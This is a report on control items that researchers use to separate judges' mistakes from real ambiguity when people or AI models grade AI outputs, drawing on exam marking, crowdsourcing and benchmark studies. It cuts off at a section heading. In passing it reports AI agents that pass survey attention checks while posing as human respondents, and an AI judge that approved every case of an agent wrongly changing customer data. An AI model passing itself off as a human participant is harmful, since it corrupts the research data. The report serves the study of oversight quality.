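# Unambiguous control items for estimating how often judges of AI outputs make mistakes

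## What control items are and what they are meant to measure

Control items are pieces of work with one indisputably correct verdict. Researchers studying how people and AI models judge open-ended work, such as essays, computer code, customer-service conversations and research reports, mix these items in with the ordinary ones to find out how often the judges make mistakes. Judges often disagree about open-ended work, partly because they make mistakes and partly because the task has more than one reasonable reading. Control items help researchers estimate how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes.

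Suppose an AI agent, a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps, analyses a survey and reports an estimate. Two reviewers with advanced training in statistics judge whether the report contains a methodological error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. One passes the report and the other fails it. The reviewer who failed it may have misread how the agent chose its sample, or the one who passed it may have skimmed over a real flaw. Both may also have read everything correctly and differ only over what counts as "serious". It is impossible to tell from the two verdicts alone which of these happened.

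Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, asked human reviewers essentially this question about 40 analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers for each. The average pass rate was 69%. Agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. At that pass rate, 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict on roughly six analyses in ten. The analyses dealt with questions such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, where a competent analyst can defend several choices of variables, samples and models. Some of the disagreement is therefore probably legitimate, but we cannot tell how much from the verdicts alone.

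Judges can sometimes find a cause of their disagreement by talking to each other. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people independently judged 120 conversations in which an AI agent handled an airline or retail customer's request. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with company policy, leaving 42 conversations in dispute. They then met and settled on one reading of the criterion, that a conversation complies if its final state complies, even if the agent made and corrected mistakes along the way. When they judged the conversations again separately, agreement rose to 74%, leaving 31 in dispute. The improvement may come partly from the meeting removing one of two readings of the criterion and partly from the judges catching earlier slips on a second look. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31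 after the second round, because both people had become more likely to answer "compliant".

In this report, a *judge* is a person or AI model that gives an AI output a *verdict* of pass or fail. An *item* is one output that a judge has to decide on. *Real items* are the outputs that a study is about, whose right verdict nobody knows in advance. Two judges *disagree* on an item when their verdicts differ. An *error* is a wrong verdict on an item that has a right one. *Ambiguity* means that the instructions or the output allow more than one defensible verdict. If both pass and fail are defensible for an output, no judge can be in error about it.

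Disagreement between judges is visible in the data, but error and ambiguity are not, and judges who agree can still be wrong. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that people who label data can agree because they all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way or share the same wrong assumption. In Im's study, an AI judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, yet it passed all 11 conversations in which, according to the human judges, the agent had wrongly changed a customer's data.

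### Four sources of disagreement

School examinations raise the same problem, since many examiners mark written answers against a common mark scheme. In its November 2018 statement *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, Ofqual, the regulator of school qualifications in England, distinguishes four sources of disagreement between examiners: procedural error, attentional error, inferential uncertainty and definitional uncertainty. The statement's examples come from *A study of hard-to-mark responses* by Morin, Black and colleagues, in which experienced examiners marked biology and English language scripts and then discussed 120 of the most contentious answers.

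*Procedural error* is a failure to follow the marking procedure. For example, one English language marker put an answer in the right quality band but took the mark from the scheme for a different question, which had a different maximum mark.

*Attentional error* is a failure of concentration. For example, a biology student wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", when the blood vessels are what narrow. Examiners scanning for the keyword gave the mark anyway.

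*Inferential uncertainty* arises when an answer contains too little evidence to determine what the student meant. For one answer to a genetics question, the mark depended on whether a handwritten letter was F (a dominant gene variant) or f (a recessive one). Marks for that answer ranged from 0 to 2.

*Definitional uncertainty* arises when the mark scheme is too imprecise for examiners to choose between two views of quality. For example, one student listed two correct features of fungal cells and added two incorrect ones. The scheme had no rule for extra wrong answers, so some examiners ignored them and others took a mark off.

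Ofqual counts procedural and attentional errors as errors because a correct mark exists, and the examiner would have given it by following the procedure or reading carefully. Under inferential or definitional uncertainty, two examiners can read carefully, follow every rule and still give different marks, with nothing in the answer or the mark scheme to show that either is wrong. Ofqual therefore accepts that such an answer can have more than one legitimate mark.

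The same division appears in the judging of AI agents. *Data Annotation as Measurement* separates cases where the instructions do not settle the verdict from cases where the material does not, much as Ofqual separates definitional from inferential uncertainty. The term "ambiguity", as defined above, covers both. For example, *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents act under risk, dropped four samples after human labelling because the scenario had no clear user request, and another four because several labels were defensible. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two reviewers accepted, edited or rejected an agent's findings about the practical impact of research. One rejected 10.1% and the other 14.4%, and part of their remaining disagreement came from using different thresholds for a "completed" impact.

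Better training or closer monitoring can reduce errors, while ambiguity calls for clearer instructions. Harvey and her co-authors cite work on managers of labelling projects who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not fix unclear instructions.

Morin and colleagues found that many disputed items fell into more than one category. Of their 64 biology answers, 51 showed inferential uncertainty, 23 attentional error and 21 procedural error. The researchers relied on what examiners said in meetings afterwards, and the examiners did not always remember the marks they had given. Sorting disagreements one by one is slow and depends on reconstructing what happened. Control items avoid this by giving an estimate of how many disagreements come from error without anyone having to identify which ones.

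### Lapses and skill errors

Both kinds of error on Ofqual's list are *lapses*, errors from inattention or a slip in procedure, which can happen on any item, however easy. Judges can also make *skill errors*, which happen because an item is hard for that judge even though it has one right verdict. For example, suppose an agent's analysis treats ten measurements from each patient as if they came from ten different patients, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. A judge who knows little statistics reads the whole report attentively, follows the instructions and passes it.

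Skill errors are due to neither carelessness nor ambiguity. The judge in the example was careful, and a competent statistician would see nothing ambiguous in the report. Anyone who considers only those two explanations will probably mistake the error for a difference of opinion, because the judge took care.

Something like this may have happened in the exam study. Under inferential uncertainty, Morin and colleagues include a subgroup they call "subtlety", for answers that looked pedestrian at first but turned out on careful reading to have more in them. One examiner remarked that "the more you read it, the more you see in it". If the quality really is there and a better or slower reader would find it, the examiner who missed it made a mistake, and the lower mark was not equally legitimate.

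Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, have a scheme that leaves room for skill. They write the error of annotator *i* on item *j* at occasion *t* as a sum of three parts:

ε<sub>ijt</sub> = β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as expertise or the lack of it, and σ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness or distraction. In one illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice gives the wrong answer about vitamin D and bone fractures. This is a skill error, and skill errors generally depend on ρ and β together. In another, an annotator labels a claim about Venus correctly one time and wrongly the next, which is a lapse and falls under σ.

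β is a problem because it combines difficulty and ambiguity in one term. A hard item with one right answer and an item with two defensible answers both raise it. When Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 sentence pairs with four annotators each, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an "error". But they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, even a defensible minority reading, and they derived the ambiguity flag from the same annotations. The result shows that ambiguity and disagreement occur together, but not how many of the departures were wrong.

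### The argument in three steps

Control items are meant to help separate disagreement caused by judges' mistakes from disagreement caused by ambiguity. Nothing about these items is ambiguous, so every wrong verdict must be an error, and the share of wrong verdicts is the *baseline error rate*. This rate is used to calculate the *expected error disagreement*, which is how often two judges would differ through mistakes alone. Judges differ on a clear item when only one of them errs; if both err, they agree on the wrong verdict. Subtracting the expected error disagreement from the disagreement observed on real items gives the *excess disagreement*, which is attributed to ambiguity.

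Exam boards count mistakes in a similar way when they monitor examiners with "seeds", answers whose marks senior examiners have fixed beforehand. Another approach is to make errors rare and then treat any remaining disagreement as ambiguity. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), two annotators worked independently from the same instructions as the AI models, and split the work into two rounds to limit mistakes from fatigue. These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure how many mistakes remain.

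The argument assumes *transfer*, meaning that an error rate measured on control items also holds on real items. One reason to doubt this is that the surest way to get an item with an indisputable verdict is to pick an easy one, and judges make few skill errors on easy items. Even lapses may vary with the material. Morin and colleagues report that examiners were more likely to overlook points in answers that were densely packed and hard to follow. If judges err more on real items than on control items, the subtraction removes too little, and the remaining errors are mistaken for ambiguity. Experiments are needed to test whether error rates transfer.

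### An invented study

In a hypothetical study, two judges each pass or fail 400 real agent outputs, and they disagree on 88 of them (22%). Both also judge 100 control items, consisting of 50 *known-good outputs*, which every competent judge should pass, and 50 *known-bad outputs*, which every competent judge should fail. Together, the judges make 100 judgements on each kind of control item. They wrongly fail a known-good output in 4 of 100 judgements (*false rejection*) and wrongly pass a known-bad one in 8 of 100 (*false acceptance*).

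A disagreement rate of 22% is within the range found in real studies. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged whether agents operating a phone had succeeded, and they disagreed 11.6% of the time on average. Im's two judges disagreed on 16% of conversations when asked whether the agent had handled the task correctly, and on 25% when asked whether it had been right to change the customer's data or leave it alone.

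Without the control items, the 88 disagreements are not enough to estimate how often the judges make mistakes. If one judge was wrong in every disagreement, the pair gave at least 88 wrong verdicts out of 800, or 11%. If every disagreement comes from ambiguity, none of them is evidence of error.

The distinction between error and ambiguity matters in studies of human oversight of AI, which measure how well people check AI outputs. If researchers count ambiguity as error, competent overseers look unreliable. Counting error as ambiguity makes overseers look better than they are, while bad outputs get through.

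In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, four maintainers (the people who decide which code changes enter a software project) reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR took that figure as the noise level and divided the AI agents' scores by it, so an acceptance rate of 34% became 50%. Yet the maintainers rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, and METR attributes part of the shortfall to subjective judgement. The maintainers may be mistakenly rejecting a third of good work, or they may have applied a stricter but defensible standard and made no mistakes.

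## The kinds of control item and what each one measures

METR estimated its noise level from one kind of control item, human-written code changes that the projects had already accepted. Maintainers could make only one mistake on these, rejecting good work, so a maintainer who accepted everything would have scored 100%. How researchers make a control item determines which mistakes it can reveal and how much it costs.

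### Attention checks

An *attention check* is a question that anyone who reads it will get right. Suppose online workers judge whether an AI agent followed company policy in customer-service conversations. Partway through, the form tells them to select "fail" on the next question, whatever they think. Most of the evidence about such checks comes from surveys, which use two main forms. *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference*, a psychology study, included both an instruction to select "strongly agree" and a claim that almost nobody could truthfully make, "I have single-handedly sailed around the world".

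An attention check takes minutes to write and seconds to answer, and it needs no expert. It can reveal one kind of lapse, failing to read the question. Since it contains no AI output to judge, it cannot reveal a skill error, a false rejection or a false acceptance.

Passing an attention check is weak evidence even that a person is answering in good faith. Pew Research Center told 62,639 respondents to six online polls to choose "Silver" from a list, and only 1.4% chose something else. Pew separately identified "bogus" respondents, who said they lived abroad, gave several answers unrelated to the questions, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything they were asked about. Of these, 84% passed the check. Pew concluded that many of them read the questions and try hard to give answers that will seem acceptable. A judge who reads every AI output but approves all of them would also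 pass an attention check.

Some people who pass are also unable to do the work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, whose team held video interviews with the holders of accounts that looked automated. The account holders were real people outside the United States who filled in surveys for money, and many knew little English. Someone with little English can find the word "Silver" in a list but be unable to find the flaw in a ten-page report.

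Careful people also fail attention checks. Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022), in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that 61% of the respondents who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found the checks controlling or annoying, and more complied when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check. Others fail by mistake. In *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed one of three checks, but decided that it was easy to make a mistake among so many questionnaires. They relaxed the rule and kept six more people in the study.

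Confusing wording also causes failures. The polling company Morning Consult tested a check that told respondents to ignore the earlier instructions and select two particular items. More than half failed, and many of those who failed had selected one of the two. According to *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, failure rates in earlier research ranged from 5–9% on simple checks to about 60% on demanding ones. That study excluded 616 of its 2,000 participants for failing at least one of two checks.

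The failure rate on attention checks is a poor substitute for the baseline error rate. A researcher could get 1.4% or more than 50% depending on how the check is worded, and neither figure would show how often the same people misjudge an AI output. Attention checks are better for finding people who aren't reading at all, and one failure is a weak reason to remove a judge.

### Attention checks and AI respondents

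Attention checks used to offer some assurance that a person was reading the question. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. According to CloudResearch, the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials.

A high pass rate in a test does not mean that AI agents are common among paid participants. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent on a managed platform would also need a credible account history and have to avoid the platform's monitoring over many surveys. They add that nobody can check Westwood's main claims independently because he withheld his code. One of the five researchers works at Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

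Two preprints disagree about how common AI respondents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and in at most 1% on each of the other platforms. The flagged responses were of low quality and looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of modern AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives the rates as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk.

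The false-positive rate of 2.4% accounts for less than half of the 6% on Prolific, so it does not explain the gap between the two preprints. Differences in detection methods may explain more of it. The first preprint relied on a tool made by Prolific, which also funded the work. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outside researchers could not verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to the tool. Both preprints nevertheless found a far higher rate on Mechanical Turk than on the other platforms, so researchers who recruit judges there have the most reason to worry.

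People may also ask a chatbot for help with some questions and answer others themselves. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, puts reported use of language models at close to a third in paid online tasks that involve a lot of text, such as judging research reports or essays. A worker could read the attention check, answer it correctly and paste the long report into a chatbot. Control items that ask for a verdict on an output are more useful here because they measure how accurate the verdicts are, whether a person or a chatbot produced them. They still have a weakness when two judges consult the same chatbot, because both may make the same mistake and agree on the wrong verdict.

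### Gold questions drawn from the real material

A *gold question* looks like an ordinary item, but researchers have set its answer beforehand. Known-good and known-bad outputs are gold questions too if judges cannot tell them apart from the rest. Researchers can also have experts settle the verdicts on ordinary items from the real material before judging starts. Exam boards use items of this type, called seeds, to monitor examiners.

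Gold questions became common in paid online labelling, where companies divide a large job into small tasks and pay strangers a few cents to do each one. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes how one such company, CrowdFlower, used them. Workers judged whether a product returned by an online shop's search matched what the customer had searched for. For the search "iphone", an iPhone matches but an iPhone case does not. Experts from the shop had already judged the gold questions.

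Each worker first answered 20 gold questions as training, and those who failed were not paid. After that, the worker saw five more gold questions for every 20 ordinary results. When a worker made a mistake, CrowdFlower's system showed the correct answer and the reason for it. Workers with low accuracy got a warning and, if they didn't improve, lost access to the task. Of the 149 workers who did the training across five versions of the experiment, 33 (22%) failed it.

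CrowdFlower used gold questions to train workers and remove bad ones. Le and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Snow, Ipeirotis and their co-authors, who kept the gold answers hidden and used them afterwards to estimate how often each worker was wrong. On a movie-rating task, Ipeirotis gave less weight to error-prone workers' answers, and accuracy rose from 95% to 99.8%. Methods for combining several people's labels have built on this idea. In *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023) report that even a small number of known answers can make the combined labels more accurate, and that they help most when few people label each item.

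Removing judges who get gold questions wrong can make the estimated error rate too low. Suppose that every judge gives a wrong verdict on 10% of clear items, and that each answers ten gold questions. A rule that removes anyone with two or more wrong answers would remove about 26% of the judges, even though all of them are equally reliable. The remaining judges would have got an average of 5.3% of the gold questions wrong, so an estimate from those answers would be about half their true error rate of 10%. Feedback causes a different problem, because a judge who learns from each mistake has a different error rate at the end than at the start.

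Gold questions, which have known answers, also measure errors only on the kind of judgement they test. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, asked online workers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech. At least a fifth of each worker's judgements were on gold questions, and the researchers excluded workers who failed 20% or more of them. Because argument quality is fairly subjective, these questions covered only whether the argument was for or against the topic.

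The workers agreed well on which side an argument supported, with an average kappa of 0.69, but their kappa on quality was only 0.1. Toledo and colleagues reasoned that the high agreement about sides showed that workers had read the arguments carefully. That is plausible, and it makes careless reading a less likely explanation of the disagreement about quality. But the question was in effect a harder attention check, because a worker can know which side an argument supports and still be a bad judge of its quality.

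In a second task, workers chose the better of two arguments, and this time the test questions were about quality. The researchers first used pairs whose earlier quality scores were far apart, and later used pairs on which at least 90% of workers had agreed. These questions come closer to measuring skill at the real task. However, if at least 90% of workers agreed on a pair, at most 10% of them got it "wrong", so the selection rule limits the error rate. Real items with a correct but less obvious answer never become test questions.

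Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a similar approach, in which a system chooses gold questions from ordinary work based on workers' responses and accuracy. The system drops questions that prove too subjective. It also drops old ones, which makes sense because people who return to a task can learn the answers, as Le and colleagues warn.

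Gold questions from the real material can reveal both lapses and skill errors, though a single wrong answer rarely shows which one occurred. They can reveal false rejections if some of the outputs deserve to pass, and false acceptances if some deserve to fail. They cannot show how judges do on outputs the experts couldn't settle, because those outputs never become gold questions. They mainly require time from experts and judges. In both the CrowdFlower system and Toledo's study, about a fifth of the paid judging went on items whose answers the researchers already had.

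### Known-good outputs

Suppose reviewers have to decide whether AI-written summaries of court rulings are accurate enough to publish. To make a known-good output, a lawyer could write a summary, or correct one written by an AI, and a second lawyer could check every statement in it against the ruling. Researchers can also use work that someone else has already accepted, as METR did.

A known-good output reveals false rejections. These may be lapses, as when a reviewer overlooks a paragraph of a summary and fails it for leaving something out, or skill errors, as when a reviewer mistakes a correct but unfamiliar legal term for an error. Some reviewers also assume that their job is to find faults, so they report faults in summaries that have none.

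When judges compare AI outputs, researchers can catch those who perceive differences that do not exist by showing them the same output twice. *On Crowdsourcing-design with Comparison Category Rating for Evaluating Speech Enhancement Algorithms* (2023) used this kind of control in a listening test, where participants compared recordings of speech before and after software had tried to remove the noise. Each set of eight pairs came with one gold question, in which the same noisy recording played as both the "before" and the "after". The expected answer was that the two sounded about the same, and the researchers allowed a difference of one step on the scale in either direction. They used the answer to decide which participants' responses to keep.

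Known-good outputs cannot reveal false acceptances, because they contain no flaws for the judge to miss. They also take the most work to make. Someone has to check the whole output to show that it deserves to pass, while one serious flaw is enough to show that it deserves to fail. Checking a short summary may take an hour. Checking a long data analysis by an AI agent could mean rerunning the code, tracing where the data came from and deciding whether each statistical choice was sound.

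### Known-bad outputs made by damaging a good one

Researchers can make bad outputs by damaging a known-good one. For example, an analyst might take a sound survey analysis and duplicate half of the responses, so that the sample looks larger and the result more certain than it is, while leaving the rest of the report unchanged. The analyst then knows exactly what is wrong, and can make several bad analyses from one good one with little extra work.

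A known-bad output reveals false acceptances. A judge who passes an output with an obvious flaw has probably had a lapse, but if the flaw takes statistical knowledge to notice, the cause may be a lapse or a lack of skill. How often judges notice planted flaws depends heavily on how subtle the flaws are, so a false acceptance rate only makes sense alongside a description of the flaws.

Human evaluations of machine translation have used damaged items for years. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs regular competitions in which people score the output of translation systems. In its method, called direct assessment, each person moves a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how well a translation conveys the meaning of the original text. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), which followed WMT's method, explains that artificially degraded translations,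 called "bad references", are mixed with the ordinary ones to identify unreliable workers. A degraded translation might have an unrelated phrase in the middle of an otherwise good sentence, and someone who reads it properly should give it a low score.

WMT then discards scores from people who do badly on the quality-control items. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that in the 2019 competition, the organisers adjusted the remaining scores because some people use the slider more generously than others, then averaged each system's adjusted scores to get its result. They typically collected 1,500–2,500 scores per system for languages with enough available raters.

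Quality control can leave many segments without a usable score. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the 2020 competition had an average of 0.47 usable scores per translated segment for English to German, and 0.86 for Chinese to English, because quality control removed some scores. More than half of the English–German segments therefore had no usable score. The raters for that language pair were researchers and translators, while those for Chinese to English were online workers, so anonymous workers may not be the only raters who lose scores this way. These figures count scores rather than people, so they don't show what share of the raters failed.

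*Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) describes a smaller project with a more explicit pass criterion. Three people scored each translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. The set included wrong translations from a model that usually does badly on this language pair but produces words similar enough to mislead an inattentive reader. A score above 34 out of 100 on one of these counted as a mistake. As the work went on, each rater saw one of four emojis, depending on whether they had misjudged less than a quarter, up to half, up to three quarters, or more than three quarters of the wrong translations.

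A fixed limit such as 34 is simple, but it can treat generous raters unfairly. Someone who gives wrong translations 40 and good ones 95 can tell them apart but still fails every check. Comparing each person's scores for damaged translations with their scores for undamaged ones would be fairer. Pass/fail verdicts don't have this problem, since a judge who passes a known-bad output has made an error however generous they are.

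### Why pass/fail studies need both good and bad outputs

If a study's control items are all known-good outputs, a judge who passes everything will appear to make no mistakes. The same is true of a judge who fails everything when the items are all known-bad. In the search study by Le and colleagues, the correct label for about 83% of the ordinary results was "not matching", so a worker could get about 83% of them right by choosing that label every time.

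Toledo and colleagues discarded anyone who answered "yes" to at least 80% of the quality questions. This removes people who click "yes" without thinking, but it may also remove honest judges. If 85% of a set of AI outputs are good, an accurate judge will pass about 85% of them. How often a judge passes known-bad outputs shows whether a high pass rate comes from carelessness or from good outputs.

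Speech-quality tests use both kinds. ITU-T P.808, the International Telecommunication Union's standard for online listening tests, has people rate recordings for quality. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) describes a competition that used this method, in which people rated recordings in groups of about ten. Each group included a gold clip with a known quality, such as a clean recording or a very poor one, and a trapping question, an attention check that tells the listener which rating to select. The organisers used the answers to both to filter out "spam" raters. *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing* (2020) recommends including both in every task. It notes that trapping questions are an obvious form of quality control, whereas a gold clip sounds like any other clip.

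A listener who gives every recording the top mark would pass the gold check on a clean clip and fail it on a very poor one. Someone with broken headphones may fail either, even if they are listening carefully, so listeners in the competition also compared two gold samples every hour to check that their surroundings and equipment were still good enough. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, examined the effect of gold and trapping questions on reliability separately from that of headset and environment checks. A review form that cuts off the end of long reports might cause a similar problem for judges of AI outputs.

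The balance of good and bad control items can also influence the judges, at least when they get feedback. Le and colleagues gave five groups of workers different mixtures of gold questions, then had all five judge results that were mostly "not matching". The workers had learned from the gold questions which answer to expect. Those whose gold questions were 8% "not matching" recognised 70% of the "not matching" results, while those whose gold questions were 84% "not matching" recognised 83%. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group with roughly equal numbers of "matching" and "not matching" gold questions.

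Even without feedback, a study should report false rejections and false acceptances separately. Suppose a lenient judge passes 30% of known-bad outputs and never fails a good one, while a strict judge fails 30% of known-good outputs and never passes a bad one. With equal numbers of each kind of output, both have an overall error rate of 15%, but they make opposite mistakes and would disagree on 30% of the control items. If the researchers in the invented study had used only known-good outputs, they would have reported an error rate of 4% and missed the false acceptances, which were twice as common.

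| Kind of control item | How researchers make it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Write a question that anyone who reads it will get right | Lapses, mainly not reading | Skill errors, false rejections and false acceptances | Minutes to write, but may exclude careful judges |
| Gold question from the real material | Ask experts to fix the verdict on ordinary items beforehand | Lapses and skill errors; false rejections and false acceptances if the set includes both good and bad outputs | Errors on outputs whose verdict the experts could not settle | Expert time, and about a fifth of the judging in two of the studies above |
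| Known-good output | Produce or choose a good output and check all of it | False rejections, from lapses or lack of skill | False acceptances; a judge who passes everything looks perfect | The most expert time per item |
| Known-bad output | Add a serious flaw to a known-good output | False acceptances, from lapses if the flaw is obvious, and also from lack of skill if it is subtle | False rejections; a judge who fails everything looks perfect | Low once a known-good output exists |

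## Making sure a control item has only one right answer

A control item measures mistakes only if nobody could reasonably defend the other verdict. If someone could, a judge who gives that verdict is marked wrong without having made a mistake, which inflates the baseline error rate.

Suppose that five of the 50 known-good outputs in the invented study are ambiguous without the researchers knowing it, and that each judge fails such an output half the time. On the other 45, the judges wrongly fail 4%. Of the 100 judgements on known-good outputs, about 3.6 would then be real false rejections, and five more would be defensible verdicts that the researchers score as false rejections. The measured rate would be 8.6%, more than double the real one. Two judges who err independently differ on nearly twice as many items as each gets wrong, so the researchers would expect mistakes to cause disagreement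 on about 16% of good outputs instead of 8%. The judges disagreed on 22% of the real outputs, so the researchers would attribute most of that disagreement to mistakes and miss much of the ambiguity in the real outputs.

A control item with the wrong official verdict distorts the measured error rate even more. If the researchers label a flawed output as known-good, careful judges will fail it, and each such item can add two percentage points to the false rejection rate.

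Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of discarding every item that some judge gets wrong. The remaining items look indisputable, but the measured error rate is zero however careless the judges are. Researchers therefore have to establish that an item has one right answer without relying on the answers of the judges in the study. They can build the item so that the answer follows from how they made it, or ask experts to decide and write down their reasons. Many accept any verdict on which several people agree, which is the weakest of these methods.

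### Flaws that researchers insert themselves

A researcher who damages a good output knows exactly what changed. That doesn't guarantee that the change made the output bad.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how often it does by building a benchmark of 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. In each pair, one proposal describes an experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is a copy with one methodological flaw inserted by an AI model. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changes 2% of it. AI checkers then rejected pairs if the edit made no difference to the experiment, or if a reader would need the original paper to spot the flaw.

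People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer first chose the sounder proposal, or answered "unclear", without knowing which one contained the flaw. They then saw the flaw and rated the pair. *Valid* meant that the flaw was real and made the original clearly better. *Ambiguous* meant that the flaw might be real but the reviewer wouldn't confidently include the pair in the benchmark. *Invalid* meant that the change was a defensible choice or an improvement, or that the original already had the flaw.

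The reviewers rated 166 pairs (79%) valid, 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid. The sample overrepresented pairs that strong AI models had got wrong. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 81–91%.

So about one inserted flaw in seven did not clearly make the proposal worse, even after several rounds of automated checks. At that rate, seven of the 50 known-bad outputs in the invented study would not be clearly bad. If each judge passed those seven half the time, they would account for seven of the study's eight false acceptances. The share is probably lower for cruder flaws, because Ebadian and colleagues wanted subtle ones and removed pairs that a group of AI models found easy.

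When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new method was a legitimate alternative, or that the seriousness of the change depended on details the proposal didn't give. One wrote that both choices were valid and that researchers should probably report both. Other reviewers doubted that the supposed flaw would have the effect the researchers described, or thought the change was too small to matter. An analyst who damages a report to make a control item can choose an edit with any of these problems without noticing, because the analyst already believes the change is a flaw.

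The blind choices predicted the ratings well. Reviewers preferred the original in 123 pairs, and later rated 114 of these valid and none invalid. They preferred the flawed copy in 73 pairs, and later rated 46 of these valid. Keeping only the pairs where the reviewer had preferred the original would have raised the valid share from 79% to 93%, but it would also have discarded 52 of the 166 valid pairs. In those 52, a qualified reviewer had overlooked the flaw or been unable to choose. Some are *hard-but-clear items*, which take skill or effort to judge but still have one right verdict. Reviewers may have rated others valid only because they had been shown the flaw on screen. A second reviewer for each pair would have helped to tell these two kinds apart.

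Difficult items also tend to be more ambiguous. Reviewers rated 93% of pairs as valid when at least two of the three strongest models had solved them, compared with 66% when all three had missed them. Anyone who looks for difficult control items will therefore collect more ambiguous ones and has to check them more carefully.

The benchmark only needs the flawed proposal to be worse than the original. But in control items for pass/fail judging, the flawed proposal must be bad enough to fail and the original good enough to pass. A reviewer could rate a pair as valid and still pass both proposals.

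### Verdicts that experts fix in advance

Exam boards rely on expert judgement for their control items, which they call seeds. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for Ofqual, describes how four boards monitor examiners who mark on screen. Senior examiners choose the seeds and give each one a single "definitive" mark. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner doesn't know which answers they are. An examiner whose mark is within a set tolerance of the definitive mark continues marking. One who falls outside the tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop.

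Checking examiners' marks against a definitive mark works well for short factual questions. In 2015, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark in about 95% of 2.2 million comparisons on physics questions, most of which were worth six marks or fewer. Agreement is lower on questions worth more marks, probably because longer questions are more complex and subjective.

A later update, also called *Marking consistency metrics*, uses about 16.2 million marks that examiners gave to seeds in 2017 to estimate how likely a student is to receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification. The probability ranges from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, but the boards' systems record only one, so an examiner who gives another legitimate mark looks inconsistent.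 They expect the probabilities would be "somewhat higher" if they could count the other legitimate marks, but the boards hold no data on them. The figure of 0.52 therefore reflects both mistakes and ambiguity in unknown proportions, so it doesn't show that English examiners make far more mistakes.

The definitive mark may also be wrong. The boards keep no formal record of who decided it for each seed, so Rhead and colleagues had to assume that the process introduced no bias. They note that if examiners' most common mark differs from the definitive mark, the senior examiners may be the ones who are wrong. If senior examiners wrote down their reasons, such as "no mark, because the student names the blood and not the vessels", a colleague could check them against the mark scheme.

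In the 2016 report, Rhead and colleagues point out that a seed with low agreement may still be useful because it exposes a real problem with the marking, and they want informative seeds to stay in the pool. Perfect agreement may mean very little, since every examiner will give zero to a blank answer, even on a question worth 20 marks. The update warns that boards could easily improve their figures by using only seeds that are straightforward to mark.

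A tolerance of a mark or two handles some of the ambiguity by accepting several marks as correct. Pass/fail verdicts leave no room for a tolerance, so if the experts think both verdicts are defensible, the output has to be left out of the control items.

### Work that somebody has already accepted

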